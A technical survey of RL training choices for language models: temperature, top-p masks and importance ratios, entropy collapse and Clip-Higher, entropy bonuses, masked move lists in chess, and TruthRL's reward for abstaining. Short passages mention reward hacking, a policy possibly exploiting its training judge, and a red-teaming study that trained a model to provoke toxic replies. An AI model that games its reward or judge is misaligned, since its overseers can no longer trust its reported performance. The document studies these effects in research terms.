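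At high enough temperatures, the text becomes incoherent. Before training Qwen3-4B, An and colleagues measured its accuracy on AIME 2024 at different temperatures. Accuracy was stable between 0.6 and 1.4, fell slightly between 1.4 and 1.55, and then collapsed as noisy tokens appeared. They recommend starting training at the temperature where accuracy just begins to fall, because the rollouts are varied but still mostly coherent. That temperature was 1.4 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.7 for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A temperature that works for one model may therefore not suit another, and comparing the variety of the rollouts directly is safer.

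The best temperature also changes during training. An and colleagues found that the same temperature produced less varied rollouts after 800 steps, so they raised it at each stage, which worked better than keeping it constant. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) warns that a temperature that looks best in a short trial can cause collapse later, and that testing many temperatures over long runs takes a lot of compute.

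Other methods vary the temperature within a response. *Let it Calm* (2025) starts with a high temperature to produce different approaches, then lowers it to protect the quality of the rest. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the model to choose the temperature from its internal state. The learned temperature rises at words such as "assume" and "consider" and falls during calculation. This suits the long solution in the first table, where variety helps at the unusual step but does harm afterwards.

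Raising the temperature doesn't always restart progress. In *POLARIS V2*, An, Li and colleagues describe a 4B model that stopped improving after about 300 steps. Neither a higher temperature nor an added reward for entropy gave an obvious gain. AIME 2025 accuracy rose from 88.0% to 91.8% when they removed problems whose correct and incorrect solutions shared few intermediate results. Their explanation is that when two solutions share most of their steps, the updates to the shared part roughly cancel, so training concentrates on the step where the solutions diverge.

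### Truncation and the sampling mask

Temperature makes an improbable token more or less likely, whereas truncation removes it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p.

With top-p set to 0.95, the policy in the first example cannot generate "I don't know" at T = 1, however many rollouts are sampled. The token that begins an answer has a probability of 0.99, so it is the only token the sampler can choose. If the sampler applies temperature before truncation, as is usual, "I don't know" is still impossible at T = 1.4 but becomes possible at T = 1.6.

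In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) made truncation part of the training method. They suspected that training was unstable because a language model chooses from so many tokens (about 50,000 for GPT-2). Their method, natural language policy optimization (NLPO), extends PPO with a mask inspired by the invalid-action masks used in games.

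NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy and updates it only periodically. At each token, this copy determines the top-p set, and the current policy samples only from that set. This mask adapts to the task, but more slowly than the policy. It is meant to let the policy specialize while limiting reward hacking.

Ramamurthy and colleagues report that NLPO was more stable than PPO and performed better, in both automatic and human evaluations. They also kept a KL penalty. In a task that rewarded positive continuations of film reviews, training without this penalty easily reached a high reward but produced less natural text.

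PPO and GRPO usually reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates, so the policy soon differs from the version that produced the text. To correct for this, they weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, a technique called importance sampling. Truncation causes a problem here because the ratio makes sense only if both probabilities refer to the same set of possible tokens.

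The table shows a choice among four tokens with top-p set to 0.95.

| Token | Old policy | Old policy as sampled | New policy | New policy with the old mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.556 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.444 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Before any update, the ratio for A should be 1, but a trainer that divides the full policy's probability by the probability used in sampling gets 0.60/0.625 = 0.96, even though the policy has not changed. After the update, the same calculation gives 0.40/0.375 = 1.07 for B, although B's share of the allowed probability has risen by a factor of 0.444/0.375 = 1.19. The full policy can also produce C and D, but the sampler could not, so the rollouts contain no evidence about them.

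*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a model released that December, solves this with a "Keep Sampling Mask". The trainer records which tokens truncation removed during sampling and removes the same ones when it computes the new probabilities. Recalculating the mask from the new policy would work less well because, in the example, the new top-p set would include C and so would again differ from the set used in sampling.

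DeepSeek wanted to keep truncation because it stops extremely improbable tokens from entering rollouts and becoming targets for the update. It reports that top-p sampling with the stored mask kept the model's language consistent during training. This addresses a problem in R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* links the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. But DeepSeek gives no scores for the effect of top-p sampling with the mask, and it also rewarded language consistency directly, so the mask's own contribution is unclear.

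The update does not directly change the logits of masked tokens, as with the proper masking that Huang and Ontañón tested in a strategy game. When only one token remains, its masked probability is 1 regardless of the parameters, so that position provides no gradient. In the "I don't know" example, training could not directly adjust the choice between answering and abstaining, although updates elsewhere might shift it. Unlike a grammar mask, a top-p mask can exclude a good answer simply because the policy currently gives it a low probability.

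### Entropy collapse and the upper clipping bound

Reinforcing a successful rollout makes similar rollouts more common, which gives training more chances to reinforce them. Entropy can then fall until the rollouts for a prompt are nearly identical, a failure called entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. For a choice between two tokens, that is like the more likely token's probability rising from 95.3% to 98.7%.

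Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. If the formula holds for a given run, a policy that loses most of its entropy early has little room left to improve.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse. It also finds that more severe collapse is associated with worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely. This is a particular concern for abstention because Chow's rule depends on knowing how likely an answer is to be right.

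Clipping can speed up the collapse. To keep updates small, PPO and GRPO track the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. They stop rewarding further increases once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and further decreases once it falls below 1 − ε, where ε is usually 0.2. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that the upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 is unrestricted because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1.

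DAPO raises the upper bound to 0.28, a change called Clip-Higher, but keeps the lower bound at 0.2 because loosening it could push some tokens' probabilities to zero. If a token's probability rose to its limit with every batch of rollouts, going from 0.01 to 0.1 would take 13 batches with an upper bound of 0.2 and 10 with 0.28. The token would also have to appear in a successful rollout each time, so clipping slows learning on top of the difficulty of sampling the token at all.

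The system trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model and added its techniques one at a time. Scores are average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore rollouts cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty near the length limit | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token, not every rollout | 42 |
| + replace unanimous groups | 50 |

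DeepSeek's comparable model scored 47 after twice as many training steps. Clip-Higher clearly kept entropy higher, but its 2-point gain is weak evidence that it improves accuracy. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for its own model's 32-attempt AIME 2024 score, which would mean about 1.7 points for the difference between two scores. The gains also depend on the order in which the changes were added. The largest gain, 8 points, came from discarding groups that were all right or all wrong and sampling new prompts until the batch was full. Clip-Higher may have contributed to that gain, since groups with more varied rollouts are less likely to be all right or all wrong.

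Higher entropy doesn't always improve learning. When *Scaling Up RL* varied the clipping bounds, an upper bound of 0.4 reduced entropy collapse and gave the best validation score. Tightening the lower bound from 0.2 to 0.1 also raised entropy but made results worse, because the policy learned less from its failures. In DAPO's runs, entropy rose unhealthily because very long rollouts containing gibberish and repetition received too small a penalty per token. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that Clip-Higher prevents entropy collapse but doesn't keep performance from stalling later.

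### Why an entropy bonus can reward noise

A more direct remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the training objective. The bonus doesn't distinguish between sensible alternatives and meaningless ones. If the policy is certain of the next token, its entropy is zero. Moving 0.1% of the probability to one good alternative raises the entropy to 0.008. Spreading the same 0.1% evenly over 50,000 other tokens, almost all of them nonsense in that context, raises it to 0.019, so the bonus is more than twice as large. A 1,000-token response would then have a 63% chance of containing at least one of these tokens.

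In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used an entropy bonus and a gibberish penalty to train a small GPT-2 model to write varied prompts that provoke toxic replies from other models. For prompts in the form of instructions, they subtracted a classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt was gibberish from the reward. They applied this penalty to all their reinforcement learning methods, including those without an entropy bonus, so its use doesn't prove that the bonus caused gibberish.

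The limits of the bonus were clearer in their tests on a separate task, continuing film reviews. A weight of 0.01 worked well, but a weight of 1.0 considerably reduced the share of prompts that provoked toxic replies. The bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. Rewarding the policy for prompts that differed from earlier ones worked better, because a policy can be random and still repeat the same few ideas.

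*Scaling Up RL* calls a fixed entropy bonus "notoriously brittle". It tested a version that switches the bonus on and off to keep entropy near a target. This reduced collapse, but the target was another sensitive setting to tune. NVIDIA chose Clip-Higher and a small KL penalty instead. The KL penalty helps preserve entropy because the reference model still has varied outputs. Unlike an entropy bonus, it does not favour random tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability.

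### Settings in recent training runs

Most of the 2025 and 2026 reports that give full sampling settings use a temperature of 1 or higher with few rollouts per prompt. When a row lists several temperatures, they apply to successive stages.

| Source and model | Temperature | Rollouts per prompt | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL*, 1.5B | 1.2 | 16, with 32 in two later stages | Clipping bounds 0.2 and 0.4, KL coefficient 0.0001 |
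| An and colleagues, POLARIS-7B | 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 | 8 | Reuse of saved correct responses |
| An and colleagues, POLARIS-4B | 1.4, 1.45, 1.5 | 8 | Reuse of saved correct responses |
| An and colleagues, POLARIS V2, 4B | 1.2, 1.3 | 8 | Partial credit for intermediate results |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) | 1.0 | 8 | Top-p 0.95, no top-k |

According to *POLARIS*, earlier open projects typically left top-p and top-k off during training. Truncation can also work at scale when the update uses the same mask as sampling, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model than any in the table.

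The reports differ on whether to use a KL penalty. DAPO omits it because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. DeepSeek-V3.2 varies the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. NVIDIA keeps a small penalty and argues that removing it suits base models, whereas its own model could already reason coherently before reinforcement learning. NVIDIA also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy so that the penalty doesn't block further improvement.

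## Exploring chess moves by shortening the list of allowed moves

A higher temperature makes rare outputs more likely, but it also adds errors elsewhere in the text. When the possible answers are few enough to list, a trainer can instead tell the policy which ones it may still choose. Verbalized Action Masking (VAM), a method from February 2026, does this in chess. Each prompt lists the allowed moves, and the trainer removes those the policy has already tried so that it explores others. A grammar mask also restricts outputs, but its purpose is to keep them valid.

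### When every rollout picks the same move

A chess policy writes some reasoning and then a move, but its reward depends only on the move. If eight rollouts reason differently but end in the same move, their rewards are equal and every GRPO advantage is zero. If seven rollouts choose a move worth 0.60 and one chooses a move worth 0.59, dividing by the group's standard deviation produces advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, but the policy learns only a trivial preference. Neither group provides any information about a much better move that no rollout tried.

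If training includes a KL penalty, a group of rollouts with equal rewards still affects the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 maths problems for which 512 rollouts had been either all correct or all incorrect. The KL term dominated the updates, so they mainly kept the policy close to the reference model.

Larger groups don't help much if the policy almost never produces the right answer. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows this with a task in which the policy must find a three-colour passcode. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the untrained policy succeeded in 60% of attempts, and GRPO with groups of 16 raised this to 100% within eight updates. When it was red-red-green, even groups of 256 contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. A learner that ruled out each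 combination it had tried would eventually find the passcode, but independent rollouts can keep repeating the same wrong ones.

Sampling again has the same weakness. *GDEPO* (2026), a method for training models to write formal proofs, keeps sampling until it finds a correct proof or reaches a limit, but it doesn't rule out what the policy has already tried. Other methods choose which prompts get more rollouts. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that this choice can't create a gradient on a prompt the policy has no chance of solving. VAM changes the prompt itself, which can raise that chance.

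### How the list gets shorter

For each position, training works as follows:

1. The prompt gives the position, all the legal moves and a list of allowed moves. The allowed list can start with every legal move or with a shortlist from the dataset.
2. The policy samples eight replies, each with some reasoning and one move inside a tag.
3. A parser checks that the move is readable, legal and on the allowed list. If it fails any of these checks, the attempt ends with a fixed negative reward.
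4. A valid move earns a score between 0 and 1 from the chess engine Stockfish. The score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw.
5. If a reply contains the target, which is the highest-scoring move on the list, sampling stops for this position. Otherwise the trainer strikes out every valid move the policy tried and returns to step 2, for up to four rounds.
6. The trainer updates the policy with GRPO on the groups from all the rounds.

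Suppose a position has six legal moves, A to F, with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. F has the highest score, so it is the target. The policy picks A with probability 0.96, B with 0.02, C with 0.01, D with 0.005, E with 0.003 and F with 0.002. Assume that when the list is shortened, the policy picks only from the remaining moves and keeps the same relative preferences among them.

| Round | Allowed moves | Chance that F appears in eight rollouts | Moves sampled | Advantages |
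|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 1.6% | A eight times | A 0 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, F | 34% | B five times, C twice, D once | B +0.63, C −0.38, D −2.39 |
| 3 | E, F | 98% | E five times, F three times | E −0.77, F +1.29 |

In the third round, the policy samples F and training reinforces it. If all 24 rollouts had used the full list, the chance of sampling F at least once would have been 4.7%. A real model may not keep the same relative preferences, because a shorter list is a new prompt and can change its reasoning.

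In this example, however, no group contains both A and F, so no update directly teaches the policy that F is better than A. The policy learns to prefer F to E when only those two are allowed, and this preference has to carry over to the full list. Once F becomes likely enough to appear in a first round, GRPO can compare it with A directly.

### From a soft constraint to a hard one

The list in the prompt is only an instruction, so the policy can still choose a struck-out move. The penalty gives it a reason not to. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the policy with the highest objective gives each output a probability proportional to

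reference model's probability × e^(reward/β).

A penalty of c points therefore multiplies the weight of an invalid output by e^(−c/β). VAM uses β = 0.001, so a penalty of 0.01 would multiply that weight by about 0.00005. As c grows, the factor approaches zero, which is the probability an output mask gives to invalid outputs. This formula describes the best possible policy, but a policy may still produce invalid outputs during training.

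A very large penalty has a cost under GRPO. Suppose a group in the third round contains five choices of E, two of F and one invalid move:

| Penalty | E (score 0.3) | F (score 0.9) | Invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.32 | +1.58 | −1.58 |
| 1 | +0.02 | +1.12 | −2.35 |
| 10 | +0.33 | +0.50 | −2.64 |

With a penalty of 10, the invalid move dominates the standard deviation, and the update reinforces the poor move E almost as much as F. The penalty should therefore be large enough to enforce the list, but not so large that it hides the differences between valid moves.

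Penalizing a move where it is not allowed can also discourage it where it is allowed. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied game-playing agents that rarely get to use certain actions, such as descending a staircase. Each update that discourages the action where it is invalid also lowers its probability elsewhere, because the same parameters are used in both situations. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, if all n actions are equally likely at the start, the probability of descending when the agent first reaches a staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where K grows with every earlier update.

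By the same mechanism, penalizing move A after the trainer has removed it from the list could make the policy avoid A in positions where it is the best move. The risk may be smaller for VAM because the prompt states which moves are allowed, so the model can learn to base its choice on the list. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test language models.

### Why the list is in the prompt

Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the same probability distribution that the update adjusts. VAM keeps training on-policy because the policy samples without a mask, given a prompt that includes the list of allowed moves, and the update uses the same prompt. If a mask is applied to token probabilities during sampling, training stays on-policy only if the update uses the same mask. The naive masking that Huang and Ontañón tested leaves the mask out of the update.

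VAM also uses each rollout for only one update, because the batch and the mini-batch used for each update are the same size, 128.

Putting the list of allowed moves in the prompt also lets it influence the reasoning. If a mask applied only to the final move, the policy could generate a long argument for move A and then have to output move F. With the list in the prompt, the policy can compare the allowed moves from the start.

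### Puzzles and full games

The baselines follow an earlier chess experiment in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), in which Hwang, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO. The models learned nothing meaningful unless the prompt listed the legal moves, and with the list they levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved. None of the untrained models could correctly predict the board after one to five given moves, so Hwang and colleagues suspect that a lack of chess knowledge was the main obstacle.

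The VAM experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either on a fixed dataset of 100,000 positions or on positions from games that the policy played during training against a weak setting of Stockfish. The GRPO baselines used the same kind of engine scores and eight rollouts per group, but did not shorten the list of allowed moves.

A third baseline used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. For each of the 100,000 positions, the developers sampled eight replies from the model and kept those that gave the known solution. Only 5.73% of the 3B model's replies and 8.90% of the 7B model's did. At the 3B model's rate, a group of eight replies would contain the solution at most 38% of the time on average, so exploration could improve considerably.

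The developers tested the models on 10,000 held-out puzzles and measured how often each chose the listed solution in one attempt. Hwang and colleagues used a harder test that required the whole sequence of moves, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

On the fixed dataset, with the same total rollout budget, VAM reached higher puzzle accuracy than GRPO for both model sizes. The 3B model trained with VAM beat the 7B model trained with GRPO. Both methods beat supervised fine-tuning. VAM's advantage suggests that narrow exploration, and not only missing chess knowledge, was limiting the GRPO models. The advantage doesn't come simply from generating more text, because the rollout budgets matched.

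However, the prompts differed in wording as well as in the list of moves. The VAM prompt describes the allowed moves as a shortlist of "the most relevant, often-promising candidates", while the baseline prompt has no such description. Testing the VAM prompt without removing any moves would show how much the wording matters.

The developers scored full games by average centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. Stockfish evaluates the position before and after each of the model's moves, and any drop counts as a loss. A move that turns an advantage of 80 centipawns into a disadvantage of 20 loses 100. The model played 50 games against each of two Stockfish opponents, and the developers averaged the losses within each game and then across games.

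VAM had a lower average loss than GRPO against both opponents and for both model sizes, while supervised fine-tuning did much worse. The developers credit the shrinking list for the gain over GRPO, but the choice of training positions probably explains part of it. In this comparison, VAM trained on positions from its own games, while the published settings list no training opponent for GRPO. When the developers compared VAM's two training methods, the fixed dataset gave better puzzle accuracy and playing against the engine gave lower losses in full games.

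They also tested three rewards for the GRPO baseline on puzzles. The expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, worked better than the probability of winning alone or the move's rank among the legal moves. Hwang and colleagues had found less difference between a predicted win probability and a rank. In their experiments, both rewards led to similar final accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, but the win probability worked better throughout training for Llama-3.1-8B.

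The notation for moves also affects learning. VAM writes a move as its starting and ending squares, such as e2e4. Standard chess notation adds a plus sign for check and a hash sign for checkmate, which VAM leaves out because they give tactical hints. Hwang and colleagues found that models learned much better with standard notation and suggested that this was because it was more common in the models' original training text. The hints may be another reason. In one of their examples, the list of legal moves includes "Qg7#", which marks the move as checkmate, and the trained model chooses it.

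### Where the method stops working

VAM needs a list of possible actions short enough to put in a prompt. One position in the paper by Hwang and colleagues has 33 legal moves, which is manageable. But if all eight replies in each round gave the same move, four rounds would try only four of the 33. If all eight replies in a round are invalid, the trainer has no move to remove from the list.

The method also needs a scorer that can identify the best move, because otherwise the trainer can't tell when to stop. Stockfish can score every legal move, but few other tasks have such a scorer. VAM's developers acknowledge that larger sets of actions would require generating candidates during training, and that other tasks might have only approximate scorers.

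The supervised baseline is a weak test of whether the model could simply learn by imitating known best moves, because it included only positions that the model had already solved at least once. Hwang and colleagues trained models directly on the best moves, without reasoning, and these models did worse than those trained with graded rewards.

Training on shortened lists can also give the model the wrong preference. The trainer never removes the target, because sampling stops once a reply contains it, but it can remove the second-best move or one that ties with the target. A shortlist from the dataset may also lack the best legal move from the start. In the six-move example, the second round reinforces B, although A and F both have higher scores. This is harmless only if the model learns that B was the best move tried from that list, not that B is a good move in general.

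Mathematical solutions can't be listed like chess moves, because removing one solution would leave countless rewordings of it. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea that needs no list. After a wrong answer, the policy is shown that answer and told to reflect and try something else. During training, the share of retries that repeated the failed answer quickly fell to near zero.

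ReAPO also makes the missing comparison between A and F, because it calculates advantages over first attempts and retries together. If 16 first attempts fail and 2 of their 16 retries succeed, each success gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. With standard GRPO, the model would learn nothing from the 16 first attempts alone. Each advantage applies only to the tokens of its own attempt, so a failed first attempt isn't rewarded when its retry succeeds.

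Dao and colleagues scored only the trained models' first attempts. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 31.0% with ReAPO and 28.8% with GRPO, and Qwen3-1.7B averaged 22.0% and 21.1%. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B trained with ReAPO beat GRPO with twice the group size and matched that run's best accuracy with 39% fewer generated tokens. Retrying therefore helped more than drawing extra independent samples. But each retry has to fit in the context along with the failed attempt, so most of their experiments allowed only one retry.

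## TruthRL: a neutral score for "I don't know"

More exploration can help a policy find a better chess move, but it can't supply a fact the policy never learned. For questions that depend on such facts, a designer can use a ternary reward, which in its simplest form gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) used an early reward of this type in *Learning When Not to Answer*. Their program answered questions by moving step by step through a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which city a president lives in. They added a "no answer" move and found that the program always chose it if it earned as much as a correct answer. They settled on 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong one. On a public set of questions, the program then answered 58% of them, and its accuracy on the questions it answered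 rose from 25% to 40%. The share of all questions it got right fell by only 1.3 points. When a correct answer earned only 0.625 points, however, the program answered almost nothing, although answering everything with 25% accuracy would have earned about 0.08 points per question.

### Three classes of answer

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the scheme of 1, 0 and −1 to language models in *TruthRL*, first released in September 2025. They prompt the model to reason, put its final answer in a box, and answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then judges the response against a reference answer, with instructions that numbers must match almost exactly and lists must contain exactly the same items.

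The judge can return only 1 or 0, so its score doesn't distinguish an abstention from an error. Another step has to identify the abstentions, most likely by searching for the fixed phrase.

Wei and colleagues compare this ternary reward with a binary one that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Under GRPO, the binary reward has the same effect as the usual 1 and 0. The table shows the advantages for three groups, each with eight rollouts, two of which are abstentions.

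| Group | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | none | 0 | 0 |
| Same group | Ternary | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Same group | Ternary | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Same group | Ternary | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |

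In the first group, the binary reward provides no learning signal, while the ternary reward reinforces abstaining. In the second group, the policy usually answers correctly, and the ternary reward discourages abstaining, though less than it discourages the error.

Wei and colleagues call any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer "anti-abstention". This label is too broad, because the update still reinforces abstaining in the third group. The update discourages abstaining only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, that is, above Chow's 50% threshold, as *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also shows.

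When Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the binary reward soon reduced abstentions to nearly zero, while the ternary reward kept a substantial share. Under the ternary reward, the share of abstentions rose steadily in groups with no correct answer and fell in groups with at least one. The fall could mean that correct answers usually outnumbered wrong ones in those groups, but correct answers could also have displaced abstentions where they didn't, since a correct answer always has a higher advantage than an abstention.

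### Results against supervised and binary-reward training

The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The set is small: Pan and colleagues, who reused it, count 656 questions. Wei and colleagues tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the last two of which require combining several facts. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents, such as web pages or Wikipedia passages. Their main measure is

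truthfulness = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × abstention rate − w₃ × hallucination rate,

where the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The default weights are 1, 0 and 1. With these weights, truthfulness is simply the average ternary reward, so the measure favours the ternary reward from the start. The separate rates are more informative.

The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B. All values except truthfulness are percentages. R-Tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning that first samples 256 responses to each question and changes the reference answer to "I don't know" if none is correct.

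| Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | −16.4 | 41.1 |
| Yes | Supervised | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 | −17.8 | 41.1 |
| Yes | R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | −8.7 | 45.1 |
| Yes | Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 52.3 |
| Yes | Ternary reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 | 70.3 |
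| No | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −20.9 | 37.7 |
| No | Supervised | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | −50.3 | 24.8 |
| No | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | −13.6 | 37.3 |
| No | Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | −26.7 | 36.7 |
| No | Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 | 60.2 |

Without documents, R-Tuning led to almost as many abstentions as the ternary reward but did not raise conditional accuracy above its level before training. The ternary reward raised conditional accuracy from 37.7% to 60.2%.

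For Llama, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points compared with the binary reward when documents were available, and by 5.7 points when they were not. For Qwen2.5-7B, the other main model, it lowered accuracy by about 10 points in both settings. Compared with the untrained models, the ternary reward raised accuracy by 6.7 points for Llama with documents and lowered it by 1 to 4 points in the other three cases.

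The ternary reward gave the highest truthfulness in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, question set and document setting. In the other two, R-Tuning led by a point or less. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, truthfulness stayed below zero in all four cases, so even the trained models would have scored slightly better by always abstaining.

Larger models gained less because they made fewer errors to begin with. On CRAG with documents, truthfulness rose by 32 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8.5 for Llama-3.3-70B.

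Training with the ternary reward did not make the model abstain on questions it could answer in another subject. On grade-school mathematics, the model abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, up from 83.0% before training. A model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of the same problems and solved 2.4%.

### Adding knowledge and reasoning rewards

Wei and colleagues tried to improve the reward by changing it for questions the model could not answer. Before training, they marked each question for which none of the model's 256 sampled responses was correct. On these questions, an abstention earned 1 and any other response −1. With the binary reward, this change raised average truthfulness from 4.5 to 11.7 and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. With the ternary reward, it lowered truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2.

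TruthRL attributes the loss to labels that stay fixed while the policy's knowledge changes. If the policy learns to answer a marked question, the rule penalizes its correct answer with a reward of −1.

They also added a judge that scored the reasoning as useful (1) or not (0), and tried three ways to combine this score with the ternary reward:

| Reward on CRAG | Truthfulness | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
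| Ternary reward alone | 37.2 | 56.6 |
| Multiplied by (1 + reasoning score) | 37.0 | 54.7 |
| Plus half the reasoning score | 36.1 | 59.1 |
| Correct answers earn their reasoning score | 35.6 | 55.1 |

None of the three formulas improved truthfulness, and only the second improved the reasoning score. Their side effects may help explain this. Multiplication gives a wrong answer −2 if its reasoning was useful and −1 if it wasn't. Under the last formula, a correct answer with poor reasoning gets 0, the same as an abstention.

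Sampling from the current policy seems to matter more than these additions. Wei and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of better and worse responses. The resulting model had an average truthfulness score of −10.1. Collecting new pairs after each round raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth. The ternary reward with GRPO reached 25.6.

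### Dependence on the judge and the weights

Three judges scored the finished models similarly. On CRAG, the ternary-reward model's truthfulness ranged from 35.6 to 39.7 across the judges, and R-Tuning's from 14.9 to 18.0, so the ranking at test time doesn't depend on which judge is used.

The choice of judge during training made a far larger difference. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a rule-based program, the policy answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on nearly all the rest. A likely cause is that the program rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 80% of the time, but the program recognizes only half of those answers. The measured success rate is then 40%, below the 50% threshold, so training favours abstaining on a question the policy usually answers correctly.

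A binary reward would give Llama-3.1-8B the better overall score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.27 times the credit for a correct one when the model is given documents, or 0.13 times when it isn't.

Wei and colleagues justify the neutral score by comparing it with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. By Chow's rule, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 25% under the first reward and 75% under the second. The last three columns give truthfulness for different values of w₂, the weight on abstentions.

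| Abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | w₂ = −0.5 | w₂ = 0 | w₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

The neutral reward of zero is best at the default weight and when the score penalizes abstentions. A reward of 0.5 does better if an abstention is worth half a correct answer to the user. Zero is therefore a reasonable default, but not right for every use.

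### Whether the policy abstains on the right questions

Wei and colleagues examined a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The policy trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5% of them and answered the rest incorrectly, while the policy trained with the binary reward gave wrong answers almost every time. But a policy that always abstained would look perfect on this subset, so the subset can't show whether a policy abstains unnecessarily.

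Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran a better test in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026). They retrained TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions, without giving the models documents to consult. For each question on which a trained model abstained, they checked whether the starting model had answered correctly. On average, 84.3% of the abstentions were on questions the starting model had got wrong, compared with about 55% expected from abstaining at random, given the starting models' error rates. The trained models had therefore partly learned which questions they were likely to get wrong, although about one abstention in six replaced a correct answer.

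TruthRL used one judge for training and another for testing, which makes it less likely that the policy was merely exploiting the training judge. The test judge agreed with people on 91% of 300 outputs, and 25 of its 27 mistakes were rejections of correct answers.

A filter outside the model chose when to abstain as well as TruthRL did. It sampled ten more answers from the starting model, grouped them by meaning, and withheld the original answer when the ten disagreed too much. When the filter answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong. TruthRL still got fewer of its answered questions wrong, 26.9% against 31.3%, because training had also improved its answers.

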